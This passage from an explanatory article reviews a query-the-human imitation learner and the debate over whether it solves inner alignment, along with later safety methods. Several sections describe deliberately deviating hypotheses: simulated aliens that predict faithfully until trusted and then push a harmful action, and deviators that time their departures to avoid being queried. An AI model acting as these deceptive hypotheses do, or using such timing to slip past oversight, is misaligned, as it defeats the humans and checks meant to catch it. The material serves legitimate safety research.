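The result on querying allows infinitely many queries, but they must become rarer. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the sum of its cubes would be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps. If the imitator saw the human's choice at every step, the proof could bound the sum of the squared disagreements. But it sees the choice only with probability θ, which adds another factor of θ, so the bound is on the sum of cubes.

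The second result holds because evidence rarely counts heavily against a true hypothesis. The reciprocal of the true hypothesis's weight starts at 1/w and does not rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. With w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the imitator keeps the true hypothesis forever with at least 99% probability.

The other bounds are very loose at the same values. With two actions, s is about 5 × 10¹¹. Over 100 steps, the last bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if the human's probability of causing the event is below roughly 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. For the travel agent, where α was 10⁻¹⁴, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator needed only a few hundred queries. The theorem is therefore useful for things the human would never do, where the bound is zero, but gives almost no information about things the human does once in a million times.

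An inequality in the proof is more useful. While the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, each step raises the probability of any course of events, relative to the human driving, by a factor of at most 1 + θ, where θ is the query probability at that step. If the query probabilities on a drive add up to at most 2, any accident is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely as with the human driving.

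### What the guarantees assume

The most important assumption is that the human's exact policy is one of the hypotheses. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this realizability and concede that it is infeasible in many real settings, because any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but do not prove it. Foster and colleagues made the same assumption for imitators that learn from recordings, but they also required new drives to start like the recorded ones, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda do not.

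The guarantees also depend on these conditions:

- There are at most countably many hypotheses, each with a positive prior weight. This is a mild condition in theory, since all computer programs that output a policy form such a set.
- The designers set α below w. They do not know w, and the paper offers no general way to estimate it.
- For the last two theorems, the world and the human respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it.
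- The human can answer immediately, at any step.

If the designers lower α in proportion to w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, the limit on querying grows as 1/w⁴, so halving w multiplies the limit by 16. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this dependence on w a weakness and do not know whether it can be avoided. They suggest letting the human make every decision at first, which would usually raise the true hypothesis's weight before the imitator starts.

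### Hypotheses that deviate on purpose

Cohen presented the paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, under the title *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). The inner alignment problem is that training may select a model that has its own aims and behaves well only while doing so serves them. A few months later, Abram Demski observed in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that most work on the problem had been informal or semi-formal.

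A set that contains every program will contain some strange ones. Rohin Shah, one of the commenters, gave the example of a program that simulates an alien civilisation. The aliens work out that they are in a simulation and predict the human correctly until their program has a high weight. Then they predict a harmful action, hoping the imitator will carry it out. A learner that used only the most probable hypothesis could do so. The true hypothesis gives the harmful action a probability of zero, so under Cohen's rule the imitator asks the human, and the answer eliminates the aliens' program.

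The debate was mostly about how many such queries the imitator would need. Paul Christiano described a hard case with N equally likely hypotheses and N decisions. At one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis rejects the right action. In every case one hypothesis disagrees with all the rest, so the imitator can't tell the decisions apart and has to ask N times. The number of queries then grows as 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the correct hypothesis, and Christiano thought w was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

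Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case and that the paper's own bound was worse, but called the case preposterous as a picture of the real world. Most wrong hypotheses would fail early and in large groups, so each early query would eliminate many of them. After that, the deviating hypotheses' weight relative to the truth is what matters. Cohen expected many of them to deviate at the same high-stakes moments, so that one query could eliminate them together. Christiano replied that a competent deviator would avoid moments when many others deviate, because the imitator would be certain to ask then.

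They also disagreed about which kind of hypothesis is simpler and so has more prior weight. Cohen argued that a deviating program has to compute the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so the honest program should be shorter. Christiano answered that a program can be longer than another program that generates it. If the honest program needed 100 more bits, deviators could have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times its weight, and a number of queries proportional to that ratio would be unworkable. Neither offered an estimate based on real models.

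Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method that needs fewer queries in a simplified case, with two actions and a human who never varies. Suppose that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and all the deviating ones together have at most ε. The imitator chooses an action if the hypotheses that predict it outweigh the others by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the alternative. Otherwise it asks. While the total remaining weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the weight. Later queries each eliminate at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The total is of the order of

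log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, this is roughly 100 queries, whereas 1/δ would give 10,000. Christiano accepted the argument but thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also asked whether waiting for an answer is safe if many systems stop at once, as Waymo's cars did during the power cut.

Koen Holtman showed with an example that safety depends heavily on α. With ten billion equally likely hypotheses and α = 10⁻⁴, the rule keeps at most 1/α, or 10,000, of them, so the chance that it keeps the true one is one in a million. If all the false hypotheses deviate from the true one in the same way, nothing prevents the harmful action. With α = 10⁻¹¹, the imitator keeps all ten billion and asks the human. Holtman added that if the harmful action kills the human, later queries get no useful answer.

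### Whether neural networks can supply the hypotheses

Nobody can run ten billion large networks at every step, and Christiano pointed out that efficient methods are likely to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Evan Hubinger first objected that Cohen had assumed away the problem by starting with a perfect Bayesian learner. He withdrew this objection after Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which may well select a deviating model. But Hubinger maintained that real training is a local search that finds one easily reached model, so the true hypothesis may never be found and compared with it.

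Kosoy suggested training a population of networks from different starting weights and checking how well they agree, which is close to what robust imitative planning does. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to be highly correlated, and more so as they grow. Vlad Mikulik raised the same concern about correlated errors, and Cohen agreed, limiting the claim to a theoretical solution for idealised Bayesian reasoning. The evidence on shared errors in an earlier section mostly supports the critics, although none of it involves networks that deviate on purpose.

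### Later versions of the theory

Some later work replaces the Bayesian part. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) assumes that if a mentor approved an action in a similar situation, the action is probably safe in the current one. The agent then needs only a way to measure the distance between situations. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* to prove that an agent can learn in a world where some errors are permanent, while both its queries and its total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than the number of steps. This approach is easier to compute than a posterior over all programs, but it relies on the distance measure, which feature collapse can make misleading.

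*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies the idea to an agent that maximises reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent normally expects 0.9 and L = 100, a 2% chance of a permanent −100 is enough for a mentor to take over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if a short program can recognise some unprecedented event, a mentor will cause it before the agent's own policy does. This protection is weaker for harms that take a long program to describe.

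The mentors also act at random times so that the agent can learn from them, and the fraction of steps on which they act shrinks very slowly. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still act about 70% of the time after a million steps. The true environment must again be among the hypotheses. Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable approximations to future work.

### Comparison with the worst-case rule for plans

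Robust imitative planning and Cohen's imitator both score an option by the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it, but they use the scores differently. Suppose two hypotheses give three actions probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), so all three minimums are 0.01. Robust imitative planning treats this as a tie, and the goal term determines which action the car takes. Cohen's imitator takes each action with probability 0.01 and asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.97. Unlike AdaRIP, it needs no separate threshold for disagreement, but the designers still have to choose α.

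The theorems also assume an imitator that draws its actions at random, so they do not cover a planner that searches for the best plan. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents that maximise reward but are penalised for departing from an imitative model. In a new situation, an ordinary Bayesian imitator must give some probability to actions that the human would never take, because it cannot rule them out. If it gives such an action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty for always taking that action is only about 10 bits. They proved that after a simple unprecedented event, some policy with nearly maximal reward has a small penalty, however much data the imitator has seen. When they trained a language model with this kind of penalty, the results were bad but not catastrophic.

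In theory, taking the minimum closes this gap. If any hypothesis the imitator has kept gives the action zero probability, the penalty is infinite. This supports the planner's use of the minimum rather than an ordinary average, provided one of its models is right about the dangerous plan. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues could not test the remedy because the ideal imitator is intractable.

The theorems cover a finite number of actions, so they do not directly apply to plans made of continuous positions. The obvious extension would take the lowest density that any model assigns to each possible plan and ask for help with the remaining probability. Suppose that two models predict 40 two-dimensional positions with the same spread σ, and that their centres differ by only half of σ in each coordinate. Over 80 coordinates these differences add up, and the two distributions share only about 2.5% of their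 probability. The car would ask for help 97% of the time, although both plans might be good. A usable version would have to ignore differences that do not affect safety, and the theory does not specify which those are.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) offers a version that needs only a handful of existing models. The algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it abstains. With k = 2, s = 1 and one attempt, the hypotheses in the left-or-right example again give the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, with a 0.3 chance of abstaining. Allowing a second attempt reduces the chance of abstaining to 0.09 but multiplies the probability of each action by 1.3.

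This method requires that enough of the models are safe, rather than that one hypothesis is exactly true. Models that deviate together remain a concern. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) found that the method's protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposed identifying such models by their record of rejected outputs and excluding them from the decision.
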